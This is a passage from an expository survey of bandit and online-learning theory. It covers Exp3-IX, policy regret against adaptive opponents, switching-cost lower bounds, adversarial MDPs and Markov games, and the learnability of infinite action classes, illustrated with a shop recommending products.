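Poland's *FPL Analysis for Adaptive Bandits* analyses the perturbed leader against adaptive opponents with bandit feedback, with regret of order T^(2/3). Exp3.P achieves regret of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors and dependence on the number of actions, using forced exploration and a bonus added to its reward estimates. Many researchers believed that no high-probability bound was possible without forced exploration.

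### Exp3-IX: a small change to the estimate

Neu (2015) proved in *Explore no more* that the forced exploration is unnecessary. His algorithm, Exp3-IX, changes one step of Exp3. It divides the observed loss by p + γ rather than by p, where p is the probability with which the shop chose that product and γ is a small positive number. The learning rate η keeps the value recommended for Exp3, and γ is half of η, or about 0.00042 for two products and a million customers.

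Adding γ hardly changes the estimate for a product that the shop shows often. At p = 0.3, a missed sale counts as 3.329 instead of 3.333, but at p = 0.001 it counts as 706 instead of 1,000. No estimate can exceed 1/γ, or about 2,402. However, the estimates are now too low on average, and at p = 0.001 the average is 71% of the true loss. This makes a rarely shown product look slightly better than it should, so the shop tries it slightly more often.

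IX stands for "implicit exploration", a technique that Kocák, Neu, Valko and Munos first used for learners that also see the rewards of some actions they did not choose. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes it as a trade between bias and variance. Implicit exploration makes the estimates less variable by biasing them rather than by distorting the choice of actions, as forced exploration does.

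The key step of Neu's proof is to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no action's estimated total loss exceeds its true total loss by more than ln(K/δ)/(2γ). Let X be an action's estimated loss minus its true loss in a single round. Neu shows that exp(2γX) has an average of at most 1, given everything that happened in earlier rounds. The product of these factors over all rounds therefore also has an average of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K. Taking logarithms gives the bound for one action, and adding up the K failure probabilities extends it to all of them.

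Nothing in this argument requires the opponent to fix the losses in advance. They only have to be settled before the current draw, so they may depend on every earlier one. The rest of the proof is the usual analysis of exponential weights, which compares the shop's estimated loss with that of any fixed product and works for any sequence of estimates. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

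R(T) ≤ 2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT/ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ).

With two products, a million customers and δ = 1%, this bound is about 16,060 sales. The algorithm's settings do not depend on δ, so the bound holds at every confidence level at once. Averaging over the levels gives an expected regret of at most about 7,400 against any adaptive opponent. A shop that cares only about the 1% level can tune the algorithm to it, which lowers the bound to 2√(2KT ln(K/δ)), or about 9,200. The best earlier bound, for a method with forced exploration, was about 16,800.

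Using settings that shrink over time instead removes the need to know T but raises the leading term by a factor of √2. Neu also extends the guarantee against a watching opponent from the best fixed action to moving benchmarks. A variant called Exp3-SIX competes with every sequence of actions that switches at most S times. When tuned to a given δ, its regret is at most 2√(2KTS ln(KT/(δS))) with probability at least 1 − δ.

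### Where watching can still cost something

With finitely many actions, adaptive opponents do not change the √T rate by more than logarithmic factors, but Auer and Chiang proved that such opponents can rule out some combinations of guarantees.

A privacy requirement makes the classical reduction hard to use. In private online learning, the learner publishes a prediction rule in each round and then receives a labelled example, such as a patient's record and diagnosis. *Differential privacy* requires that changing any one example barely alter the probability of any sequence of published rules. A parameter ε limits how much the probability can change, and smaller values mean stronger privacy.

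Suppose first that some rule in a known class labels every example correctly, so that regret is the number of mistakes. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case without privacy. If this dimension is finite, a private algorithm by Golowich and Livni (2021) makes on the order of log T mistakes against an oblivious opponent, but their bound against an adaptive one was about √T. *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) gives an algorithm that makes on the order of log T mistakes against adaptive opponents too. No private learner can do better in terms of T, so an opponent who watches does not change the rate here. In both algorithms, the constant grows doubly exponentially with the Littlestone dimension.

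The classical reduction could not settle this question, even though the learner sees each example in full. Golowich and Livni's algorithm puts each example at a random place in a collection of trees, and its later predictions depend on where the earlier examples went, so its randomness persists from round to round. Running a separate copy for each round would satisfy the reduction's premises, but every copy would release information about the same records, and the privacy losses would add up.

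Li and colleagues' bounds for the two kinds of opponent differ when the class need not contain a perfect rule. For a fixed class, ignoring logarithms, the regret bounds are of order √T/ε + T^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) against adaptive opponents and √T + T^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) against oblivious ones. With a million rounds and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, these are about 10,500 and 1,500 mistakes. Both are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might close the gap.

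In *Partial Feedback Online Learning*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove a separation in learnability itself. Their learner predicts a label for each item, and several labels may be acceptable, as when a photograph shows more than one animal. After each prediction, it sees one acceptable label but does not find out whether its own was acceptable. The opponent reveals the full sets of acceptable labels only after the last round. In the "oblivious" setting, the opponent sees the probabilities the learner gave each label in past rounds, but not the labels it drew. In the "public" setting, it sees the drawn labels as well. Both opponents can react to the learner, so neither is oblivious in the usual sense.

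Their example uses the positive integers as labels. For each item, every integer is acceptable except one, which can vary by item. A learner that guesses uniformly between 1 and T picks the excluded integer with probability at most 1/T in each round. In the oblivious setting, its expected number of mistakes over the whole game is therefore at most one.

In each round of the public setting, the opponent reveals an acceptable label to which the learner gave a probability of, say, at most 1%. Such a label always exists because there are infinitely many labels. After the game, the opponent looks at the learner's guesses and declares each one to be that round's excluded integer, unless it is the label already revealed. The learner is therefore wrong in at least 99% of rounds on average, whatever probabilities it uses, so the problem is not learnable.

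This opponent sees each guess before deciding whether it was wrong, which the adaptive model in the rest of the theory does not allow. If the opponent had to fix the excluded integer before each draw, uniform guessing would still make at most one mistake on average, no matter how the opponent used the earlier guesses. The timing of the feedback is also essential. Shao and colleagues prove that the same classes are learnable in the two settings if the opponent reveals the full set of acceptable labels after every round and some rule in the class is always acceptable.

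## What regret means when the opponent reacts

When the opponent watches the learner, the rewards are reactions to the learner's actions. The benchmark scores a fixed action on those same rewards, but the opponent might have reacted quite differently to that action. Arora and colleagues point out that the learner could match this benchmark only by secretly playing the fixed action while the opponent kept reacting to the original choices. Nobody can do that, so the meaning of the comparison is unclear.

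### A rival who plays tit-for-tat

Suppose the shop has a rival, and in each round both set either a high price or a low one. Each shop earns 0.6 if both prices are high and 0.2 if both are low. If only one shop sets a low price, it earns 1.0 and the other earns nothing. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026). Setting a high price counts as cooperating, and setting a low one counts as defecting. The rival plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies the shop's previous move.

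If a shop cooperates in all of a million rounds, its rival does too, and the shop earns 600,000. Defecting against those same moves would have earned 1.0 per round, so the shop's ordinary regret is 400,000. A shop that always defects earns 1.0 in the first round and 0.2 in each later one, about 200,000 in total. Its ordinary regret is zero, because cooperating earns nothing against a rival who is defecting. Judged by ordinary regret, the second shop did better, although it earned a third as much.

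A learner with low regret cannot avoid this outcome. Whatever the rival does in a round, defecting pays at least 0.2 more than cooperating, so each cooperative move adds at least 0.2 to the regret against always defecting. Exp3's regret bound of 1,665 holds against this rival, so Exp3 cooperates in at most about 8,300 of a million rounds on average. Because the rival cooperates only after the shop has done so, Exp3's earnings are limited to about 207,000.

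### Policy regret

To define the alternative, write the reward in round t as a function rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) of all the learner's actions so far. These functions contain the opponent's whole plan of reactions, so we can treat them as fixed before round 1. The two measures are

ordinary regret = max over a of E[Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)],

policy regret = max over a of Σ rₜ(a, …, a) − E[Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)].

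Ordinary regret (the pseudo-regret of earlier sections) and policy regret differ only in the history that the benchmark uses. Ordinary regret keeps the learner's own history and replaces only the current action. Policy regret replaces the whole history, so the opponent reacts to the fixed action from the start. Against an oblivious opponent, the history has no effect and the two measures are equal. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating has zero policy regret, while always defecting has about 400,000. "Policy" here means a fixed action played in every round, not a rule that maps contexts to actions.

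### A first move that decides everything

No learner can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that reacts only to the learner's first move.

For any learner with K actions, let y be the action it is most likely to choose in round 1. It chooses y with probability p, which is at least 1/K. Suppose y is the lamp and the first customer is a journalist, who buys whatever she sees. If she sees the lamp, she later writes a review that stops anyone from ever buying from the shop again. If she sees anything else, every later customer buys whatever the shop recommends.

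A shop that starts with the lamp makes one sale, and any other shop makes T, so the expected number of sales is T − p(T − 1). Always showing the kettle would have made T sales, so the policy regret is p(T − 1), which is at least 499,999 with two products and a million customers. The ordinary regret is zero in every run, because in each round all products would have earned the same. Full information does not help, because the shop chooses its first product before it has seen anything.

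With finitely many actions, adaptive rewards are thus learnable under ordinary regret but not under policy regret. The review is an extreme case, but an opponent can also make a specific algorithm suffer linear policy regret by continuing to react. Against Exp3, the opponent can run a copy of the algorithm and set each product's loss equal to the copy's probability of choosing it. Exp3 then drifts towards choosing the products with equal probability and loses about half a sale per customer, but showing one product throughout would drive that product's loss towards zero.

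### Batches against a short memory

The journalist's review affects the shop permanently, but many reactions fade. Arora and colleagues show how to learn when the opponent's memory is limited to the learner's last m actions (for tit-for-tat, m = 1). Their method, mini-batching, converts an ordinary bandit algorithm (the base algorithm) into one with low policy regret.

1. Divide the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
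2. At the start of each batch, let the base algorithm choose an action, and play it in all τ rounds.
3. At the end of the batch, report its average reward to the base algorithm as if the batch had been a single round.

If the base algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J) against adaptive opponents, the policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The proof compares the two benchmarks. In ordinary regret over batches, the benchmark is what the shop would have earned by secretly switching to the kettle for one whole batch. After the first m rounds of that batch, the opponent's memory would contain only kettles, so it would react as if the shop had shown the kettle from the start. The two benchmarks can therefore differ only in the first m rounds of each of the T/τ batches, which gives the second term. The first term is the base algorithm's regret, multiplied by τ because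 each of its rounds stands for τ real ones. The last term covers an incomplete batch at the end.

Suppose T is 1,000,000, m is 1, and the base algorithm's regret is the square root of the number of batches. With batches of 100 rounds, there are 10,000 batches, and the three terms are 10,000, 10,000 and 100, for a total bound of 20,100. Batches of 10 rounds would give a bound of about 103,000, because the opponent would react to the previous batch too often. Batches of 1,000 would give about 33,600, because the base algorithm would have only 1,000 decisions to learn from.

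In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a batch of 100 cooperative moves averages 0.594 or 0.6 per round, depending on the move before it, and a batch of defections averages 0.2 or 0.208, so the base algorithm receives higher averages for cooperation. With Exp3 as the base algorithm, the bound is about 26,750, so the shop earns at least 573,000 on average. Without batches, Exp3 earns at most 207,000.

The algorithm does not need to know m, but its guarantee weakens as m grows. With m = 50, batches of 100 rounds give a useless bound of 510,100. A shop that knew m could choose batches of 1,357 rounds and lower the bound to about 75,000. It could also leave the first m rounds of each batch out of the average. The reported rewards would then not depend on earlier batches, so a base algorithm with a guarantee against oblivious opponents would be enough.

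### The price of switching

Mini-batching raises regret from order √T to order T^(2/3), and Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method could avoid this increase. No method can avoid it with bandit feedback, even if the opponent is oblivious and the past matters only through a penalty for changing actions. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) proved this in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* for losses that may drift far outside the usual range. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved it in *Bandits with Switching Costs* for losses between 0 and 1.

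In the first construction, the kettle's loss follows a random walk with steps of about 1. The lamp's loss follows the same walk, shifted up or down by T^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million customers. While the shop stays with one product, it sees a random walk that looks the same whichever product is better. It learns about the shift only when it changes products, and the loss then also moves by a random step about a hundred times as large as the shift. The shop therefore needs on the order of 100² = 10,000 changes to find the better product, at a fee of 1 each. If it makes far fewer, it can only guess, and it loses 0.01 in about half of its rounds, or 5,000 in total.

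Over a million rounds, this walk typically wanders about 1,000 from where it began. Independent noise would stay in range, but the shop could average it out by testing each product for a long stretch and changing only once. Dekel and colleagues use a walk between these extremes. Each round's value is a random step from the value of an earlier round, whose number comes from changing the last 1 to 0 in the current round's binary number. Round 180 (10110100), for example, continues from round 176 (10110000). In a million rounds, each value is the sum of at most 20 random steps, so small steps keep the losses in range. Each change of product gives information about at most 20 rounds. The resulting lower bound, K^(1/3)T^(2/3)/(100 log₂ T), settles how fast regret grows, but for two products and a million customers it guarantees a regret of only about 6 sales.

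The dependence between rounds is essential, because if the losses are stationary, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues achieve regret of order √T, up to a factor of log log log T, with about log log T changes of action. Even with just two actions, a switching fee therefore separates the worst-case rates for stationary and oblivious rewards, which are otherwise the same.

The lower bound also applies to algorithms that weren't designed for a switching fee. Dekel and colleagues show that if an algorithm has ordinary regret of order T^α, some reward schedule makes it change actions about T^(2(1−α)) times. For Exp3, α is 1/2, so the number of changes can be nearly proportional to T.

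The table gives the best possible growth of policy regret, ignoring logarithms.

| Opponent | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with a switching fee | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Memory 1 | between √T and T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Fixed memory of 2 or more | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

With full information, a method called follow the lazy leader changes actions only about √T times, so the switching fee hardly matters. But rare changes are not enough against an opponent with memory 2. In each round, this opponent can assign the same loss to every current action and make that loss depend on the previous two actions. The full list of losses is then one number repeated, which gives the learner no more information than bandit feedback would, and the switching-fee construction applies with a delay of one round. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues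 left open which rate is right for memory 1.

### When the two regrets conflict and when they agree

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that low policy regret and low ordinary regret can be incompatible, even though policy regret looks like the stricter measure. This happens against a tit-for-tat opponent. A learner with sublinear ordinary regret defects almost always, earns about 0.2 per round and has a policy regret of about 0.4T. A learner with sublinear policy regret has to earn about 0.6 per round, so it must cooperate almost always. Leaving cooperation and returning to it earns 1.0 once, 0 once and 0.2 for any rounds in between, which averages less than 0.6. The cooperating learner's ordinary regret is then about 0.4T.

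In the paper's example, the opponent has memory 2. If the learner's last two actions were the same, repeating that action gives a reward of 1/2 and changing it gives 1. If they differed, every action gives 0. A learner that always plays the same action gets 1/2 per round and has linear ordinary regret. However, a learner can also repeat the sequence kettle, kettle, lamp, lamp. Its rewards then alternate between 1 and 0, averaging 1/2, and it has low regret of both kinds. The example as described therefore does not make the two kinds of regret conflict, but tit-for-tat does.

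The conflict disappears if both players use learning algorithms whose odds shift slowly. Let S(T) be how much an algorithm's odds would shift if its opponent's last m moves had been different, summed over all T rounds. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that each player's policy regret is at most its ordinary regret plus a constant times S(T). For Exp3, S(T) is of order m√T, so two Exp3 players have low regret of both kinds. Tit-for-tat can switch from certain cooperation to certain defection after one move, so its S(T) is of order T.

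A player can have low regret of both kinds and still earn little. Two Exp3 players in the Prisoner's Dilemma end up defecting and earn about 0.2 each per round, while two tit-for-tat players would have earned 0.6 each. The regret does not include this difference because the benchmark in this theorem changes only the last m moves, and m rounds of cooperation would hardly have changed the other player's odds of cooperating.

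In the long run, players with low ordinary regret approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which nobody would gain by committing to one fixed action if the others carried on as before. Players with low policy regret approach a *policy equilibrium*, which takes the others' reactions into account. Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, but not vice versa.

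Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues argue that policy regret uses too simple a benchmark for repeated games, because it compares the learner with a fixed action, which cannot respond to earlier play. Their *repeated policy regret* compares the learner with the best strategy, which may react to the history. A move can then affect play long after the players have forgotten it. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once, they take turns retaliating forever, although each remembers only one round.

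Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that sublinear repeated policy regret requires a comparison strategy that does not change too quickly over time, and that neither this strategy nor the opponents may have perfect memory. Limiting memory to m rounds is not enough, since a player can use its own recent moves to record older events, so they require the influence of the past to fade exponentially. This excludes strict tit-for-tat but allows a noisy version that cooperates with probability 0.9 after cooperation and 0.1 after defection. One of their algorithms has a guarantee that covers such opponents if the opponents' strategies change slowly. A simpler algorithm considers deviations in one round at a time, but its theorem for two players allows the history to change an opponent's probabilities by a factor of at most 8/7.

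### Changing rewards and changing dynamics

In a *Markov decision process*, actions can also affect which situation the learner meets next. Suppose a customer's visit to the shop's website consists of H pages. On each page the shop shows one of A products, and its choice affects which of S kinds of page she opens next. The visit is an *episode*, the kind of page is the *state*, and the *dynamics* are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action. A policy here assigns an action to each state, and the benchmark is the best fixed policy over T episodes. As in policy regret, its total reward is based on the states its own actions would have led to, but only within each episode.

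If the dynamics stay fixed, the problem remains learnable even when the rewards change arbitrarily. *Online learning with dynamics* (2020) describes an early version in which the learner knows the dynamics. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that existing algorithms achieve regret of order √T. This rate relies on each episode starting afresh. A process that never restarts can include a penalty for switching actions, with the previous action as the state, so Dekel and colleagues' lower bound of order T^(2/3) applies to it.

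Learning is much harder when the dynamics can change freely. With episodes of fixed length, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so a bandit algorithm could treat each one as an arm and eventually reach sublinear regret, though this can take a very long time. Jin and colleagues' claim that such dynamics make no-regret learning impossible is therefore too strong for this case. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible regret is of order √((SA)^H T), up to logarithms. With three kinds of page, two products and a million visits, this is about 14,700 for three-page visits and 7.8 million for ten-page visits, where the most a shop could lose is 10 million.

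Under fixed dynamics, the shop can learn what each product does on each kind of page and combine this into a plan. When the dynamics change, the best plan for the average dynamics may do poorly on the actual sequence. Wang and colleagues therefore apply importance weighting to whole visits, dividing by the product of the probabilities of all H choices. If a visit has ten pages and each choice has probability 1/2, that product is 1/1,024, so the estimates are very noisy.

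The benchmark also changes. The best policy may need the whole history of the current visit, because early pages may reveal which dynamics apply to it. In an example with two alternating sets of dynamics, Wang and colleagues find that the best policy based only on the current state has an average loss of 2/5, while one that uses the history has no loss.

Learning is easier when the dynamics change only partly. Jin and colleagues achieve regret of order √T + C, where C measures the total departure from fixed dynamics. This bound is useful when only a few visits are affected, but if one page in every visit behaves unpredictably, C can grow in proportion to T.

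*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) handles the case where the dynamics change freely at Λ consecutive steps of each episode. Its algorithm has regret of order H√(T(SA)^(Λ+1)). For one unpredictable page in a ten-page visit, this is about 60,000 instead of 7.8 million, but the shop has to know which page is unpredictable. A version of the algorithm that doesn't need this information has regret of order T^(2/3).

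More feedback removes only part of the difficulty. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) proves regret bounds for a learner who sees the dynamics after each round, under the assumption that the effect of the starting state soon fades. Schlisselberg and colleagues credit the same work with showing that sublinear regret is computationally hard to achieve even with this feedback.

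### Opponents who respond to policies

In a *Markov game*, the learner and an opponent both act in every state. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies policy regret when the opponent chooses its policy for each episode in response to the learner's. The dynamics are fixed. The opponent's memory includes the learner's current policy, so an opponent with memory 1 responds only to that policy. Three results limit what a learner can achieve.

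- If the memory is unlimited, policy regret can be linear, for the same reason as with the journalist.
- If the opponent's response rule can change between episodes, regret can grow exponentially with the episode length. This is true even of an opponent who ignores the learner, because its changing policies have the same effect as changing dynamics.
- If the memory is 1 and the rule never changes, regret can still be of the order of T or the number of policies, whichever is smaller. The opponent's response to one policy may give no information about its response to another, so the learner has to try them all. With three states, two actions and ten steps there are 2³⁰ policies, about a billion.

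Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid the third problem by assuming that the opponent is *consistent*. If two of the learner's policies agree in a given state at a given step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. Observations under one policy then help predict the response to others, and policy regret of order √T becomes possible. When the opponent's memory m is longer than 1, the learner keeps each policy for many episodes and ignores the first m − 1 episodes after each change, much as in mini-batching. The method searches through all policies, so it is impractical for large problems.

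The √T rate does not contradict the T^(2/3) lower bound for bandits, because the losses in that bound drift over time. Here the dynamics and the opponent's rule stay fixed, so the problem is more like stationary rewards with a penalty for switching.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains the same rate when the learner sees only signals about the state, such as a customer's clicks but not her intentions. Short runs of signals must distinguish the possible dynamics, and the opponent's action probabilities must vary smoothly with the learner's policy. In a one-step game, an opponent who copies the learner's action probabilities from the previous episode meets the smoothness condition, but one who stops cooperating altogether once the learner's probability of cooperating falls below one half violates it.

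The algorithm plays one policy at a time. Each run begins with m − 1 warm-up episodes, followed by at most 2 more episodes at first, then 4, then 8 and so on. The algorithm drops a policy early if the data contradict the model it used to choose that policy. Arora shows that this test is necessary, because without it a single badly chosen policy could run for a constant fraction of all episodes. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate, even against an opponent who plays the same action in every episode.

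## Large action sets: classes learnable only when rewards are stationary

Exp3's regret bound grows with the number of actions. With a million customers and about 46,500 products, the bound reaches a million sales, which is the most a shop could lose, so it guarantees nothing. A shop that can make a lamp in any shade has infinitely many actions, so it needs some prior knowledge of how sales vary between shades.

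The *reward class* F expresses this knowledge. The environment must choose from this set of functions, each of which maps actions to mean rewards. Under stationary rewards, it chooses one function f for all rounds. An oblivious or adaptive opponent may choose a new function fₜ from F in every round. The learner knows F but not the choices, and it sees only a noisy reward with mean fₜ(aₜ), such as a sale that happens with that probability. The benchmark is again the best fixed action in hindsight, not the policy-regret benchmark.

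Moving from stationary to arbitrary rewards can make learning impossible when there are infinitely many actions, but at most slows it when there are finitely many.

### The chance that one random draw is good enough

Call an action α-near-best for a function f if its mean reward is within α of the highest that f offers. The *generalised maximin volume* of a class is

vol(F, α) = sup over p of inf over f in F of P(a is α-near-best for f),

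where a is a random action drawn from the distribution p. The learner designs p, and the environment answers with the function for which a draw from p is least likely to be near-best. The volume is the probability that the best design still guarantees. For K products with arbitrary rewards, a uniform draw guarantees 1/K. If only one of infinitely many products sells, every p gives some product almost no chance, and the volume is zero.

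*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (2025), an earlier paper by Hanneke and Wang, shows that a class F is learnable from noisy stationary rewards exactly when vol(F, α) is positive for every α above 0.

A positive volume is enough. Suppose the volume is 0.1 at α = 0.05. If the shop draws 70 random shades from a good p, the chance that none of them is near-best is at most 0.9⁷⁰, or about 0.06%. The shop then has an ordinary bandit problem with 70 actions, and it loses at most 0.05 sales per customer by confining itself to the list. With more customers, it can use a smaller α and a longer list.

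To prove the converse, suppose some algorithm needs only n customers to name a near-best action with probability at least 1/2, whichever function in F is the true one. Now suppose fair coin tosses replace the customers and decide each "sale". Every possible record of n sales and failures then has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so no record is more than 2ⁿ times as likely with real customers as with coins. The algorithm therefore still names a near-best action with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹. Since the coin tosses don't depend on the true function, the same random choice of action achieves this probability for every function in F, so the volume is at least this large and therefore above zero.

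The original maximin volume, which Hanneke and Yang (2023) introduced in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* for noise-free rewards of 0 or 1, nearly determines how fast the shop can learn in that setting. If the volume is 0.01, the best algorithm needs between 98 and 460 trials to find an action with reward 1 with 99% reliability. For general rewards, the volume can be a poor guide to speed. Suppose an action is a direction in 20-dimensional space, and its mean reward is the cosine of its angle to an unknown best direction. A random direction comes within 0.1 of the best reward with a probability of about one in 72 million. Yet the optimal number of noisy trials for linear rewards in d dimensions is of order d²/ε² for accuracy ε, according to Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024) in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*. That is 40,000 here, ignoring constants, because each trial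 gives information about every direction. If exactly one of 72 million separate products sold, the volume would be the same, but the shop would need tens of millions of trials. Chen and colleagues characterise stationary learnability with a related measure, the fractional covering number, but their upper and lower bounds on the speed are also exponentially far apart.

### Customers who like half of all shades

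Suppose each shade is a number from 0 to 1, and each customer buys the lamp exactly when its shade is in a set of total length 1/2 that the customer likes. The reward class then contains every function on [0, 1] that equals 1 on a set of total length 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. Hanneke and Wang use this class to show that a class can be learnable when rewards are stationary but not when they are adversarial.

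If all customers have the same taste, a uniformly random shade sells with probability 1/2, so the volume is 1/2. The shop tries random shades until one sells, then keeps offering that shade. It fails once on average before the first sale, so its expected regret is at most 1, however many customers come.

Now there are two tastes, and a fair coin decides which one each customer has. There is also a secret shade, say 0.3. Customers with taste A like every shade below 0.5. Customers with taste B like every shade from 0.5 upwards, and also 0.3. A single point has no length, so both tastes belong to the class.

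| Shade | Taste A | Taste B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any other shade below 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 or above | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The secret shade sells to everybody, and every other shade sells to half the customers. When the shop shows one of the others, the result depends only on the coin, so the shop learns nothing about the secret shade and can find it only by happening to show it. If the opponent draws the secret shade uniformly from [0, 1] before the first customer arrives (and adds it to taste A when it is above 0.5), the shop has probability zero of ever showing it. The shop sells 500,000 lamps to a million customers, while the secret shade would have sold a million.

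Every algorithm has this average regret of T/2. So for each algorithm, some secret shade and some sequence of tastes, both fixed in advance, cause regret of at least T/2. The class is therefore not learnable even when rewards depend only on the round number.

Because the coin tosses are independent, the sales here follow one unchanging law and are stationary under the definition used so far. But the mean function of that law, which is 1 at a single point and 1/2 elsewhere, does not belong to F. The stationary problem requires the average taste to belong to F, while the adversarial problem requires this only of each customer's taste, and the average of those tastes can be far harder to learn.

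The class is not learnable even with full information, although full information would defeat this particular opponent, because the secret shade is the only one that tastes A and B share. Suppose each shade is written in binary, and a coin toss determines whether customer t likes the shades whose t-th digit is 0 or those whose t-th digit is 1. Each customer still likes half of all shades. Earlier tastes don't help predict the next toss, so any shade the shop picks sells with probability 1/2, while the shade whose digits match all the tosses sells every time.

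With a finite palette, the shop can still learn when tastes change, but more slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 shades and each customer likes 500 of them. If all customers share the same taste, the expected regret is still below 1. If tastes change, an opponent can make one shade slightly more popular than the rest, as in the hardest stationary problems with few actions. The worst-case regret is then of order √(KT), or about 31,600 lost sales for a million customers, ignoring constants.

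### Why averages decide

Over T rounds, a fixed action a earns f₁(a) + … + f_T(a) = T·f̄(a), where f̄ is the average of the functions the opponent chose. The best fixed action in hindsight is therefore the best action for f̄. This average may lie outside F, but it always lies in the *convex hull* co(F), the set of all weighted averages of finitely many functions in F.

Hanneke and Wang prove that F is learnable against oblivious opponents if and only if vol(co(F), α) is positive for every α between 0 and 1. The same condition is necessary and sufficient against adaptive opponents, so the two kinds of learnability coincide. For the customers who like half of all shades, vol(F, α) is 1/2, but vol(co(F), α) is zero for every α below 1/2. Every distribution the shop could draw from gives some shade probability zero, and the opponent can make that shade the secret.

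Many familiar classes contain all averages of their own functions, so the two conditions are the same for them. Examples are the class of all functions on K actions and the class of all linear functions of bounded size. Another is the class of smooth tastes, where each customer's chance of buying changes by at most 0.01 when the shade changes by 0.01. Averages of such functions are equally smooth, so neither a single customer nor an average of customers can like shade 0.3 but none of its neighbours. The shop can then restrict itself to 33 evenly spaced shades and lose at most about 0.015 sales per customer. Running Exp3 on these shades gives a regret bound of about 30,300 for a million customers. For T customers, the best spacing gives regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms.

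The necessity of the condition follows from the coin-tossing argument. Suppose an algorithm has sublinear regret against every oblivious opponent.

1. Take any function g in co(F), say 70% of f₁ and 30% of f₂. Before the game, the opponent draws f₁ or f₂ for each round with these odds. Action a then sells with probability g(a), independently in every round, so the learner faces a stationary problem whose mean function is g.
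2. Choose n so large that the algorithm's worst-case regret per round over n rounds is at most α/2. Then pick one of the n rounds at random. The action played in that round falls short of the best by at most α/2 on average, so by Markov's inequality it is α-near-best for g with probability at least 1/2.
3. Replace the customers with fair coins. The algorithm still produces an α-near-best action with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹, and this is true for every g in co(F) at once. The volume of the hull is therefore positive.

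Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues had already used the device in step 1 in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (2022), to prove lower bounds for a different measure. They found it more surprising that a well-behaved hull is also *sufficient* for learning against opponents who do much more than draw at random.

### From a list of actions to a list of distributions

Against an oblivious opponent, sufficiency needs little more than the stationary method. The schedule fixes f̄ before the game begins, even though the shop doesn't know it. The shop takes a distribution p that works for the whole hull, draws a list of actions from it once and runs a finite-action algorithm on the list. With a volume of 0.1 at α = 0.05, a list of 70 shades and a million customers, using Exp3, three losses add up:

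- at most 50,000 sales because the best shade on the list may be only near-best;
- at most about 24,400 sales from Exp3's regret on the list;
- at most about 630 sales, on average, from the risk that the list has no near-best shade.

The total is about 75,000 sales. As T grows, the shop can let α shrink slowly, and the regret per customer tends to zero.

This proof fails if the opponent can see the list before choosing the rewards. Take the class of functions that equal 1 on all of [0, 1] except a set of total length zero. This class is very easy, since a uniformly random shade is best with probability 1. But suppose each new customer dislikes exactly the shades that the shop has already shown. A shop that keeps to a list of 70 shades then sells at most 70 lamps, while any shade off the list would have sold to every customer. The perturbed leader failed in the same way when it drew its noise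 only once.

For this class, the shop can draw a new shade uniformly at random for every customer. The opponent has to fix the customer's taste before the draw, so each lamp sells with probability 1. But if the volume were only 0.1, redrawing from p would give a near-best shade to as few as one customer in ten, so the shop needs distributions that succeed almost every time.

Hanneke and Wang therefore define an *(α, β)-distribution cover* of co(F), which is a finite list of distributions p₁, …, p_N such that for every function in co(F), an action drawn from at least one of them is α-near-best with probability at least 1 − β. Their algorithm treats each distribution as an action.

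1. Exp3-IX, the variant of Exp3 with a guarantee against opponents who watch, chooses one of the N distributions.
2. The shop draws a fresh shade from that distribution and shows it.
3. Exp3-IX receives the result as the reward of the distribution, not of the shade.

For any f̄, the cover contains a distribution that earns within α + β per round of the best action in hindsight. Exp3-IX earns nearly as much as the best distribution in the cover, so the regret is at most (α + β)T plus a term of order √(NT ln N). For any fixed α and β, N is fixed, so the second term becomes negligible relative to T as T grows, and the shop can then reduce α and β.

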